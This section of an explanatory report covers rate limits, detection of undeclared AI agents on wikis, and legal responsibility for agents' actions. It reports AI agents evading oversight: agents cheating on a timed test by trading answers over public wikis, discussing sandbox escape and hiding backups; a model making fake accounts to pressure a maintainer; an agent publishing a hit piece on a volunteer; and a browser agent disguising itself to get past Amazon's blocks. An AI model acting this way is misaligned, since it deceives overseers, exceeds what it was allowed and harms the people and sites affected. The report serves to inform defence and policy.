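A rate limit can also vary with server load. Wikipedia runs on several copies of its database, which fall behind when the site is busy. Wikipedia's bot policy describes how a bot can attach a maximum lag to each request. If the copies are further behind than that, the server refuses the request and the bot tries again later. The bot therefore slows down when the site is busy, without anyone having to reset its speed. On smaller services such as its bug tracker, Wikimedia asks crawlers to send one request at a time, at least a second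 apart, and to stop for 15 minutes after a server error.

Server rate limits also affect honest users. In May 2026, Montgomery (2026) of the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics centre, asked for a higher limit from arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. The software that collects the institute's papers had suspended its updates because arXiv kept throttling it. In June, arXiv apologised in *Rate limit issue* (Maltzan, 2026) because its interface had been slow for several days and had limited requests too quickly. A surge of new traffic from other users had caused the problem.

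### Limits that protect reviewers

As of May 2024, Wikipedia allows bots to make up to twenty edits a minute unless they have explicit approval to go faster. Under the policy, most bots should stay well below that limit. Bots on trial, and approved bots on all but the most urgent tasks, such as undoing vandalism, should edit slowly enough for people to review their work. Renaming a category, for example, can take a week. Bots without the "bot" flag should go slower still, because their edits would crowd other people's off the lists that volunteers watch.

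A bot making 20 edits a minute makes 1,200 an hour, far more than one person can check. Suppose a site has 100 reviewers on duty who each check 30 edits an hour, or 50 a minute in total. Two bots at full speed take up 40 of those checks, leaving ten for everyone else's edits. With a third bot, the backlog grows by ten edits a minute even if nobody else edits. After eight hours, 4,800 edits are waiting, and all 100 reviewers would need more than an hour and a half to clear them if the bots stopped.

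All three bots obeyed their limit. The site also needs a cap on total requests or on how many bots may run at once.

Approving a bot saves reviewers time, because they can check a sample of its edits. If they read one edit in twenty, a bot at full speed requires one review a minute instead of twenty. AI agents' edits can take longer to check. A new paragraph with three sources may take fifteen minutes, and at that speed the same 100 people can check fewer than seven edits a minute. Sampling is also less reassuring for agents, because an agent can make a different kind of mistake on each page. Rate limits for agents should therefore depend on how long their edits take to check, much as Crossref's limits depend on the type of request.

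Companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws have a similar problem, since an expert has to read each report. Intigriti, a platform that runs such programmes, caps the number of reports that one person can have open. Intigriti's *Submission limits (open submissions)* gives newcomers two. After more than five processed reports, the limit depends on how many of the last twenty were valid:

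| Share of recent reports that were valid | Reports that may be open at once |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 2 |
| 20–40% | 3 |
| 40–60% | 5 |
| 60–80% | 7 |
| 80% or more | No limit |

A cap on open reports slows submissions when reviewers fall behind, because reports stay open longer. Wikipedia's lag rule similarly slows bots when its servers fall behind. A wiki could apply the same idea by limiting each agent to ten edits that no human has checked. The agent would then stop overnight if nobody was awake to check its work, and its operator would have a reason to make the edits easy to check.

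The sliding scale carries over less well to wikis. An operator could build a good record with spelling corrections and then tell the agent to rewrite biographies. The wiki would have to lower the limit again whenever the task changed, and would often learn of the change only from the edits. Rao's *Why can't I submit more findings* describes a similar scheme at Cantina, another platform for security reports, where limits rise with reputation and support staff can't override them.

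### Token buckets

A limit of twenty edits a minute doesn't specify how the edits may be spaced. If the site's counter resets at the start of each minute, a bot can make twenty edits just before noon and twenty more just after.

Many sites limit rates with a method called a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to B tokens. Every action uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate of r per minute until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the account has to wait. The account can therefore take at most B + r × t actions in any t minutes.

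| Bucket holds | New tokens per minute | Most actions in one minute | Most actions in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 1,220 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 905 |
| 60 | 1 | 61 | 120 |

The first row shows a common mistake. Setting both numbers to twenty doesn't limit an agent to twenty edits in any minute. The settings in the second row do. The third row would suit an agent that reads sixty pages to answer one question and then goes idle.

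For edits, the bucket should refill at a rate reviewers can sustain and be sized for the largest burst they can tolerate. A site can also keep one shared bucket, refilled at 50 tokens a minute in the example above, and require each edit to use one token from it and one from the agent's own bucket. This keeps the total within the reviewers' capacity however many agents are editing. But a single hostile operator could keep emptying the shared bucket, so the site should reserve part of it for approved bots.

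Some interfaces get a similar effect from two caps over different periods. *Rate limits*, which seems to cover only some of Wikimedia's interfaces, allows an authenticated client 100 requests a second but only 100,000 an hour. At full speed, a client would use up the hour's allowance in under 17 minutes.

Operators can run the same kind of limiter themselves. Ines Moller could tell Shelfmark to edit slowly, but the model might not follow the instruction on every run. A token bucket in the software that submits the edits would enforce the limit regardless of the model's output.

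### What to count

A cap per account works only if accounts are hard to get. The agents that traded test answers on a German wiki used about 3,700 names. At twenty edits a minute per name, they could have made 74,000 edits a minute, nearly 1,500 times what the 100 reviewers in the example can check. To keep the total within the reviewers' limit of 50 edits a minute, the site would have to allow each name only one edit every 74 minutes, which would drive human editors away.

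A site can count something scarcer than accounts, but this generally costs honest users more:

| Cap per | How an operator gets round it | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opens more accounts | Little, unless all new accounts start with a very low cap |
| Network address | Rents or borrows more addresses | People who share an address, for example in a university or on a mobile network, also share its cap |
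| Operator | Returns under a new name or web domain | They have to identify themselves, and somebody who runs several useful bots gets one allowance for all of them |
| Verified person | Pays other people to lend their identity | They have to prove who they are or own an approved device, which some people can't or won't do |

Caps per IP address are the easiest to apply, because every request arrives with an address. But they are unfair, because people who share an address share its cap. Wikimedia's lowest cap is 500 requests an hour, so fifty students running unidentified scripts from one campus address get ten each, while someone at home gets all 500. Address caps are also less effective against users who spread their requests over several addresses, as Crossref's heaviest users were already doing.

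A per-operator limit requires authentication, such as the signed requests of Web Bot Auth. Because an operator can abandon one domain and buy another, the limit for new operators matters more than the limit for established ones. If a domain costs ten dollars and a new operator can make only ten edits before someone reviews them, each unwanted edit costs at least a dollar. If the operator could make twenty edits a minute from the start, it would recover the cost of the domain almost immediately.

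A mixture is sensible for most sites. They can set a generous cap per address for reading and a low starting cap for new accounts that edit, then raise the editing cap for operators who identify themselves and whose edits survive review. Verifying people is hard to justify for ordinary reading.

### Limits on agents that stay anonymous

Some engineers hope to cap each agent's use without learning whose agent it is. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify a digital credential that its holder can use a fixed number of times. The site can count the uses but can't link one to another. On a wiki, it would work roughly like this:

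1. The wiki checks Moller once, perhaps by confirming that her account is in good standing, and issues her software a credential worth 100 edits a day.
2. For each edit, the software computes a code from its own secret, the date and a number between 1 and 100. It sends the code with a mathematical proof that the credential is genuine and the number is within the limit.
3. The wiki saves the code and refuses any code that it has already seen.

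To make a 101st edit, a credential holder would have to reuse a number, which would produce a code already on the wiki's list. All the codes change the next day because the date does. The wiki's operators can tell that a holder of a valid credential made each edit, but not which holder.

Rescorla and Barnes, whose proposal for anonymous bot authentication could use these credentials, explain why a site would want to cap each agent. A large issuer may have many subscribers, only a few of whom visit a given site, so a cap on the whole issuer would do little. They also acknowledge that anonymity rules out block lists and audits of a bot's behaviour. If one agent fills a wiki with invented quotations, volunteers can't block that agent alone or look up its other edits. Anonymous credentials therefore suit agents that read pages or buy things better than agents that edit. Cloudflare's *Anonymous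 credentials* (2025) promoted them with examples such as ordering a pizza or buying concert tickets.

The standards work has stalled. An IETF working group adopted the draft in October 2025, on condition that cryptographers review it before completion, according to IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. The group stopped work on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). Without that property, someone who stored the codes today might one day work out which came from the same agent. The draft expired in September, so Rescorla and Barnes's proposal needs a different basis, though they had said others were possible.

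The group plans to focus on alternatives that would remain secure against quantum computers. Another design, Schlesinger and Meunier's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), replaces the fixed number of uses with credits that the agent requests and then spends, so a site could require more credits for a resource-intensive search than for a single page. Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* adds that the server can't tell who is spending, and that an issuer can cancel credits by setting their value to zero.

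Since 2022, Apple has run a simpler system that supplies its devices with a limited, regularly renewed batch of one-time tokens, which websites can accept without linking a person's visits. Mozilla's *PACT*, which proposes a more open system, cites the tokens as evidence that such limits work, but criticizes their dependence on the manufacturer controlling the device. An agent on a rented server would get no tokens, and neither would a person whose computer no manufacturer vouches for.

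Some sites don't identify visitors and instead use a proof-of-work check, which gives each visitor's computer a puzzle it can solve only by trying many numbers. The site can check the answer in one step. A person barely notices a puzzle that takes two seconds, though the wait is longer on an old phone. A crawler that solves one for each of a million pages needs about 23 days of processor time, which makes bulk crawling more expensive. The check does almost nothing to stop an agent that posts fifty comments a day, since the agent would spend less than two minutes a day on puzzles.

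### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, which relies on the limited time of volunteer moderators, introduced a cap on submissions per person. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast one person could produce papers, so moderators dealt individually with the few who went well beyond it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026 and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

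Each person may now submit two papers per calendar month. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, rejected papers count towards the limit, which applies across all subjects combined. Counting rejected papers makes sense, since moderators have to read them too. The limit of three papers under consideration at once dates from 2024.

The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the cap by having different co-authors submit. Five colleagues could then submit ten papers a month. Newcomers can't easily open a hundred accounts, though, because since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Previously, an academic email address was enough. In May, arXiv also threatened one-year bans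 for people who submit careless AI-written papers.

Submissions rose again in the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 1,789 (4.4%) more than in September, so the cap didn't bring a large, immediate fall in the total.

One month can't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers arXiv would have received in October without it. Submissions that double in two years grow by almost 3% a month, which would have meant about 41,500 papers in October. The actual figure was slightly higher, but October has been a record month before. September and October both had 22 weekdays, so the calendar doesn't explain the rise. arXiv announced the cap on the day it took effect, so a rush to submit in late September can't have hidden a fall.

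The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap served its purpose. If everyone obeyed the cap, at least 21,076 people submitted papers in October. A cap of two affects only people who would have submitted three or more, so the total can still grow as more people submit one or two. Submissions to journals are growing too. Dahl (2026), who manages ScholarOne, a system journals use to handle manuscripts, reports 33% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

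The cap could have stopped a few people from sending ten weak papers each, as intended, even if total submissions rose. It could also have led those people to submit the papers through co-authors' accounts. To find out which happened, arXiv would have to compare how many papers the same people submitted before and after 1 October, how many of those papers moderators rejected, and how long everyone else waited.

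## Detecting agents that have not declared themselves

A site can apply approval rules and rate limits only to the agents it has noticed, and it treats an undeclared agent like any other visitor until someone detects it. Most signals that site owners use to find bots come from programs that are fast, repetitive or badly disguised, so an agent that edits at a human pace produces few of them.

### Signals of automation

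| Signal | What gave older bots away | What an agent at human pace still gives | Honest people who can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hundreds of edits an hour, day and night | Little, unless its operator runs many accounts | People who click through a tool's suggestions |
| Text style | The same sentence, over and over | Some habits of the model that wrote the text | People who polish their writing with AI, and a few who naturally write that way |
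| Network address | A block of addresses in one data centre | Little, if it connects through people's homes | People who use privacy tools or share a campus address |
| Account name | Random letters or a numbered series | Nothing, unless it picks a telling name | Anyone with an odd user name |
| Links between accounts | Identical posts from many accounts | Shared phrases, questions and timing | A class of students who all join on one afternoon |

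Speed alone used to identify many automated accounts. Someone who saves 300 edits in an hour is almost certainly running a program, but six edits an hour could come from a person or a program. An account active around the clock would still look suspicious, but an operator can schedule an agent to stop at night.

Writing style remains useful for detection a little longer. Volunteers who clean up AI-written text on Wikipedia maintain a guide to its telltale signs, but the guide is public, so an operator can paste it into the agent's instructions as a list of habits to avoid. Style also doesn't help detect an agent that repairs links or changes categories, because such an agent writes hardly any text.

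IP addresses have become less useful for detection because of residential proxies, which route requests through household internet connections. Baptiste's *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers* describes a wave of scraping on the wiki of OpenWrt, a project that makes software for home routers. The requests came from a huge number of home addresses, mostly in Brazil, and were extremely difficult to limit or block. Some looked odd because they claimed to come from Windows 98 or Internet Explorer 6, which hardly anyone still uses, but a scraper's operator who noticed this mistake could correct it in minutes.

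Comparing accounts is more promising than examining them one at a time, because an operator with many agents must disguise what the agents have in common as well as what each one does. Two accounts may each seem human until someone notices that they asked the same obscure question within an hour of each other.

An agent may also create the extra accounts itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other*, separate agent runs in the institute's testing, most of them by the same model, also left instructions for later agents in a public code repository.

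A moderator can also ask an account whether it is an AI. TomWikiAssist admitted being one soon after Wikipedia's editors raised the matter. Such an admission is good evidence, but operators can easily set their agents not to make one, so a moderator can't conclude much from a denial.

### HermeneuticMind on Wikipedia

On 19 March 2026, about two weeks after the trouble with TomWikiAssist began, editors reported a second suspected agent to Wikipedia's administrators. The account, HermeneuticMind, was adding AI-written text to various articles and ignoring editors' warnings. It connected through residential proxies, so its IP addresses did not help identify who ran it. It then stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

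Text style was the only one of the five signals in the table that counted clearly against HermeneuticMind. The rest of the case against it came from its conduct. A person who pasted in unchecked AI text through a proxy and ignored every warning would have left the same record, and nobody appears to have established whether HermeneuticMind was an agent or such a person.

The Wikipedian judged that neither agent was sophisticated or hard to catch. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how many other agents there were. An agent that writes carefully and apologises when corrected would not appear on the noticeboard, and one editor was willing to bet that anybody in the discussion could run an agent on Wikipedia undetected.

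### Tracing the DseWiki posts to OpenAI

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. In May 2026 AI agents began to use it to swap answers to a timed test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the dates:

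| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another old wiki |
| 24 May | They start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and clears up what looks like spam |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | The agents notice that somebody is deleting pages and make backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
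| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |
| 4 September | Independent researchers publish their findings |

The moderator therefore noticed within nine days that something was wrong. It took another 94 days for the public to learn whose agents they probably were. The moderator had enough evidence to delete the pages, but far too little to name a company or ask it to stop.

The researchers, known as the Nightingale collective, found the wiki while looking for stray agents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers wondered where else such agents might have left traces, and an AI model they consulted suggested early wikis, among other places. The moderator had deleted many of the pages by then, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

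They then had to work out who had run the agents. The most obvious clue was the names the agents posted under. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that there were more than 3,700, and that about half referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". This is weak evidence by itself, because the agents chose the names and a prankster could have chosen the same ones.

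About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This ruled out a hobbyist working from home, but Azure has thousands of other customers, so the addresses alone could not show that OpenAI was responsible.

The server logs were more specific. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* lists related traffic from ChatGPT-User and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. The ChatGPT-User traffic proves little, since anyone can ask ChatGPT to open a page. The visits are stronger evidence because the agents' activity stopped abruptly after them. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing could also be a coincidence, and the burst of edits in July means that whatever stopped the agents did not stop them permanently.

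Each clue has an innocent explanation, but they are very unlikely to all point to the same company by chance. OpenAI settled the matter on 5 September with a statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, about a "wiki incident" in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites". It classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. The statement did not include the number of sites or when OpenAI had found out. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but not when.

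The method worked partly because these agents used a company's name in public. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would choose less revealing names, rent computers elsewhere and keep staff from visiting the site. The researchers would then have had a wiki full of strange posts and no known operator to ask about them, which is roughly what happened with most of the sites that volunteers found later.

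Those sites were much easier to find than the first one. According to Axios, one volunteer gave the report's data to his own AI agent within hours of the report and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Others looked for identical strings of data, or for questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. A site that catches an agent can therefore help others by publishing samples of what the agent posted. The person who hosts DseWiki said that its operator had spent hours cleaning up, and that OpenAI had not contacted him.

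### Reconciling the counts

The researchers put the total at about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, with roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki. Reuters and *Fortune* reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, which is consistent with the researchers' figure.

Accounts of how long it lasted differ for a similar reason. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives six weeks, which fits the period from 24 May to 2 July on DseWiki. Nolan's "roughly two months" fits better if counted from the test edits on the other wiki.

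The number of further sites is less certain. By 9 September, investigators' counts ranged from 10 to 23, depending on what evidence they accepted. Most of these finds were small. For example, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher.

A check on each account would have missed almost everything, because some 17,000 posts were spread across 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five each. Even in the busiest week, all the agents together averaged little more than one edit a minute. But the wiki received 13,000 edits that week, after receiving 20 in a decade, so a simple alert on the total would have gone off at once. Small, quiet sites can set up such an alert easily. It would help a busy site less, because 13,000 edits would be a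 small part of a normal week on English Wikipedia.

### What Wikimedia found when it looked

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, investigated its own sites after reading the reports about other people's. It published the results on 5 October 2026 in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. The foundation attributes the activity to agents that it "believes" OpenAI operated:

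- They edited Wikimedia's wikis. Almost all of these were trial edits in test areas that general readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers those potentially malicious.
- They tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts.
- They sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service of Wikidata, a free database of facts.

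Nobody had sought approval for the edits. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had coordinated on its sites or compromised its data.

The queries may have contributed to a partial outage of the Wikidata service on 13 May. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026). The service was also answering other heavy users, and the timing alone doesn't show which requests overloaded it.

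Wikimedia's engineers noticed the outage immediately, but the foundation did not publicly connect it with OpenAI for nearly five months, despite having security staff, published rate limits and thousands of watchful volunteers. Deckelmann said she was concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". A hobbyist running a forum would have had little chance of tracing the source.

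The search is also difficult for the company that ran the agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to run systems that site owners can "easily identify, and choose how they interact with our services" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Signed requests would meet much of this demand, except when an agent bypasses the signing software. A company could also help by answering quickly when a site owner reports a suspicious address and the time it appeared, since only the company can check its own records.

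Site owners also need to keep records. Both investigations relied on logs and edit histories that were months old, so a site that deletes these after a week could not have taken part. Keeping them longer also means holding more data about human visitors.

### How accurate detectors are

Most of the published evidence concerns software that judges whether an AI wrote a text. Early versions were inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, after reporting that it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors attributed about 61% of them to an AI, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren fairly accurately.

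Commercial detectors have improved greatly since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them and an open-source program on texts of many kinds and lengths. The best one could catch nearly all the AI-written texts while wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of the human-written ones. That result predates the current models and may no longer hold.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not reliably identify agents. It would flag a nurse who asks a chatbot to tidy her English and then posts the result herself, and it would miss an agent that only adds categories to pages.

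There is much less evidence about accounts. The 2024 test of eight social platforms used only simple bots, and there seems to be no published error rate for any method of spotting a capable agent that edits at human pace. Such a rate would be hard to measure on a real site, because nobody knows how many agents went unnoticed. A site can estimate its false alarms by running its detector on members it is sure are human, such as those the moderators have met. If the detector flags none of 300 such people, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, though possibly not by much.

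### The arithmetic of rare agents

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to agents and the rest to people. Its detector correctly flags 90% of the agents, which is 180 accounts, and wrongly flags 5% of the people, which is 490 accounts. Only 27% of the 670 flagged accounts belong to agents.

The cause is that people outnumber agents 49 to 1, so a small error rate among people produces more accusations than a high success rate among agents. Catching all 200 agents would hardly help, because 490 of 690 flagged accounts would still be people. Reducing the false alarms makes far more difference:

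| People wrongly flagged | Agents caught | People accused | Share of accused accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 95% |

The results also depend on how common agents are. If only 20 of the 10,000 accounts were agents, the first detector would flag 18 of them and 499 people, so only about 3% of the flagged accounts would be agents. If 2,000 were agents, that share would be 82%. The same detector can therefore work well on a forum with many agents and do harm on one with few. Since no site knows its share of agents beforehand, moderators should check a random sample of flagged accounts by hand before acting on the rest.

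A second check helps if it relies on a different kind of evidence. If the forum applied another test with the same error rates to the 670 accounts, 162 agents and about 25 people would fail both, and 87% of the remaining accusations would be right. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two text detectors may well both flag the same Korean student, so it is better to combine text style with other evidence, such as links between accounts.

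Repeating one test, by contrast, increases false accusations. If the forum ran the first detector every month and its errors fell at random, 46% of the human members would be falsely accused at least once within a year. If the errors always fell on the same people, those 490 members would be falsely accused every month.

### Sanctions and appeals

With the figures above, banning every flagged account would remove 180 agents and 490 people. This makes sense only if losing a real member is less than about 37% as bad as leaving an agent in place, and few communities would accept that. A flag better justifies a step that does little harm to an innocent person, such as holding the account's next few posts for review, lowering its rate limit or asking what it is doing. Moderators can save bans for accounts where several kinds of evidence point to an agent.

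A site that punishes conduct often does not need to determine whether an account is automated. HermeneuticMind's editors did not need a detector with a known error rate, because ignoring warnings and adding unchecked text are grounds for blocking any account. Such rules do not cover an agent that behaves well but has no approval. To act against that agent, the site has to show that the account is automated, and it should then use a milder sanction, such as an invitation to register.

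Anti-scraping filters can't avoid blocking some people by mistake, but a site can make these errors easier to undo. *Wiki scriping (bis)* (Maebe, 2025) announced a filter for the wiki of Free Pascal, a programming tool. The filter banned more than 45,000 addresses within about a day based on how they requested pages, and the server became responsive again. Maebe warned that it might catch normal users and offered to unban them by hand, and the bans lasted ten weeks rather than being permanent. He posted this on a mailing list, which people could still read when the wiki blocked them. If a site puts its only appeal form behind the same block, people banned by mistake can't use it.

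Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a detector is wrong. Suppose 30% of the 490 wrongly accused people appeal, all of them win, and no agent appeals. The forum would overturn 147 of its 670 accusations and might report that 78% had stood, although only 27% were correct. The other 343 people would have left. Newcomers are especially likely to leave, since they have little invested in the site and may not know they can appeal.

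An agent may appeal at length and quote the rules, as TomWikiAssist did, so a fluent defence should count for little either way. Moderators can instead tell the accused editor which edits caused the suspicion and ask about something only the person who made them would know, such as which edition of a book a quotation came from. This takes perhaps fifteen minutes per account, or about 168 hours for all 670, so a forum should set its detector to flag no more accounts than its moderators have time to question.

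## Holding operators and developers responsible

Wikipedia's bot policy makes operators responsible for their bots' edits and requires them to repair any damage, intended or not. An operator who lets other editors switch the bot on and off is still responsible for what it does.

The operator must also be reachable on Wikipedia. Anyone who leaves a message about the bot should get prompt and civil help, from the operator or from somebody willing to stand in. An email address isn't enough by itself, because people who write to it may have to give up their anonymity.

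Wikipedia treats a bot as a second account of its operator, so editors can sanction even a pseudonymous operator for what the bot did. The prospect of sanctions deters someone who has spent years building a reputation there, but hardly deters someone who opened an account last week to try out an agent.

### The matplotlib case and anonymous operators

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had turned down its work. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to the project on GitHub. Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, as Willison (2026)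 recounts. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness.

The agent, also known as MJ Rathbun, kept working on GitHub while nobody claimed responsibility for it, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. In mid-February its operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He ran the agent with OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

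Under Wikipedia's rule, his explanation would not excuse him, because he had given the agent a way to publish and then didn't check what it published. But because he was anonymous, nobody could check what he said about his instructions to the agent or make him repair the damage. GitHub's terms make the person who opens a machine account responsible for it, but Shambaugh would probably have needed a subpoena to find out who that was. The operator had also switched between several AI models. If they came from different developers, no single company had records of the whole episode.

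An agent's claim about who operates it is weak evidence. TomWikiAssist gave Wikipedia's editors a full name, and at the time they couldn't tell whether it was right. An agent might find a name in a file on its computer, copy it from a web page or make it up. A malicious operator could also tell the agent to name somebody else. A moderator should therefore contact the named person privately and avoid repeating the name in public. The moderator can test the claim by asking the person to pause the agent at a time the moderator chooses. Somebody who can do that is an operator in the most important sense, because they can stop the agent.

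### How US law divides responsibility

Few US laws mention AI agents, so courts mostly have to apply older rules about contracts, employees and accidents. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that these rules generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for one kettle and it orders forty. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows a program to make a binding contract without human review, as long as its action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds. To decide whether the order is attributable to the customer, a court could borrow from the law on human agents. She gave the agent actual authority to buy one kettle, but she may have given it apparent authority to buy forty if her conduct led the shop to reasonably believe that the agent could place the order. Giving the agent her account and card details would support that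 belief, but the absurd quantity would make it less reasonable.

Harm to strangers falls under tort law, which lets people claim compensation without a contract. An operator may be liable for carelessness, and a developer for a defective product or a failure to warn. Under a 2025 California law, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or weren't the only ones to blame.

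If Shambaugh had sued in California, the operator couldn't have blamed the agent, but he could have argued that he never expected a personal attack. That argument would be weaker now than it was in February 2026, because the case has made such attacks easier to foresee. The models' developers could have pointed out that the operator had chosen not to supervise the agent.

European law has a gap here too. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement. Part of the debate is about who should be responsible for harm an AI system causes during testing, before a company sells it.

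### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most detailed court case on who is responsible for an agent's actions concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI assistant. If a user asks the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, and the browser carries them out.

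Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon's complaint also alleges that Perplexity bypassed a technical barrier within 24 hours in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them.

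Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon may well have had that motive, but a shop with no advertising business could make the same complaint about disguised visitors.

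In an injunction on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case went on. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, at that stage, a customer's consent was not enough if Amazon objected. Chesney relied on an earlier case in which a company called Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

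She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. Perplexity asked her to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong. She refused, and declined to suspend the order during an appeal, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the stay on 17 March, the day the order was due to take effect.

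**The appeal.** On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning in steps:

1. Only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers, so Perplexity's own computers had not accessed them.
2. Perplexity had not used the assistant as a tool to gain access either. The user had gained access, with the assistant's help.
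3. The assistant could not be the one that broke the law, because the CFAA applies to people, and the assistant is a tool.

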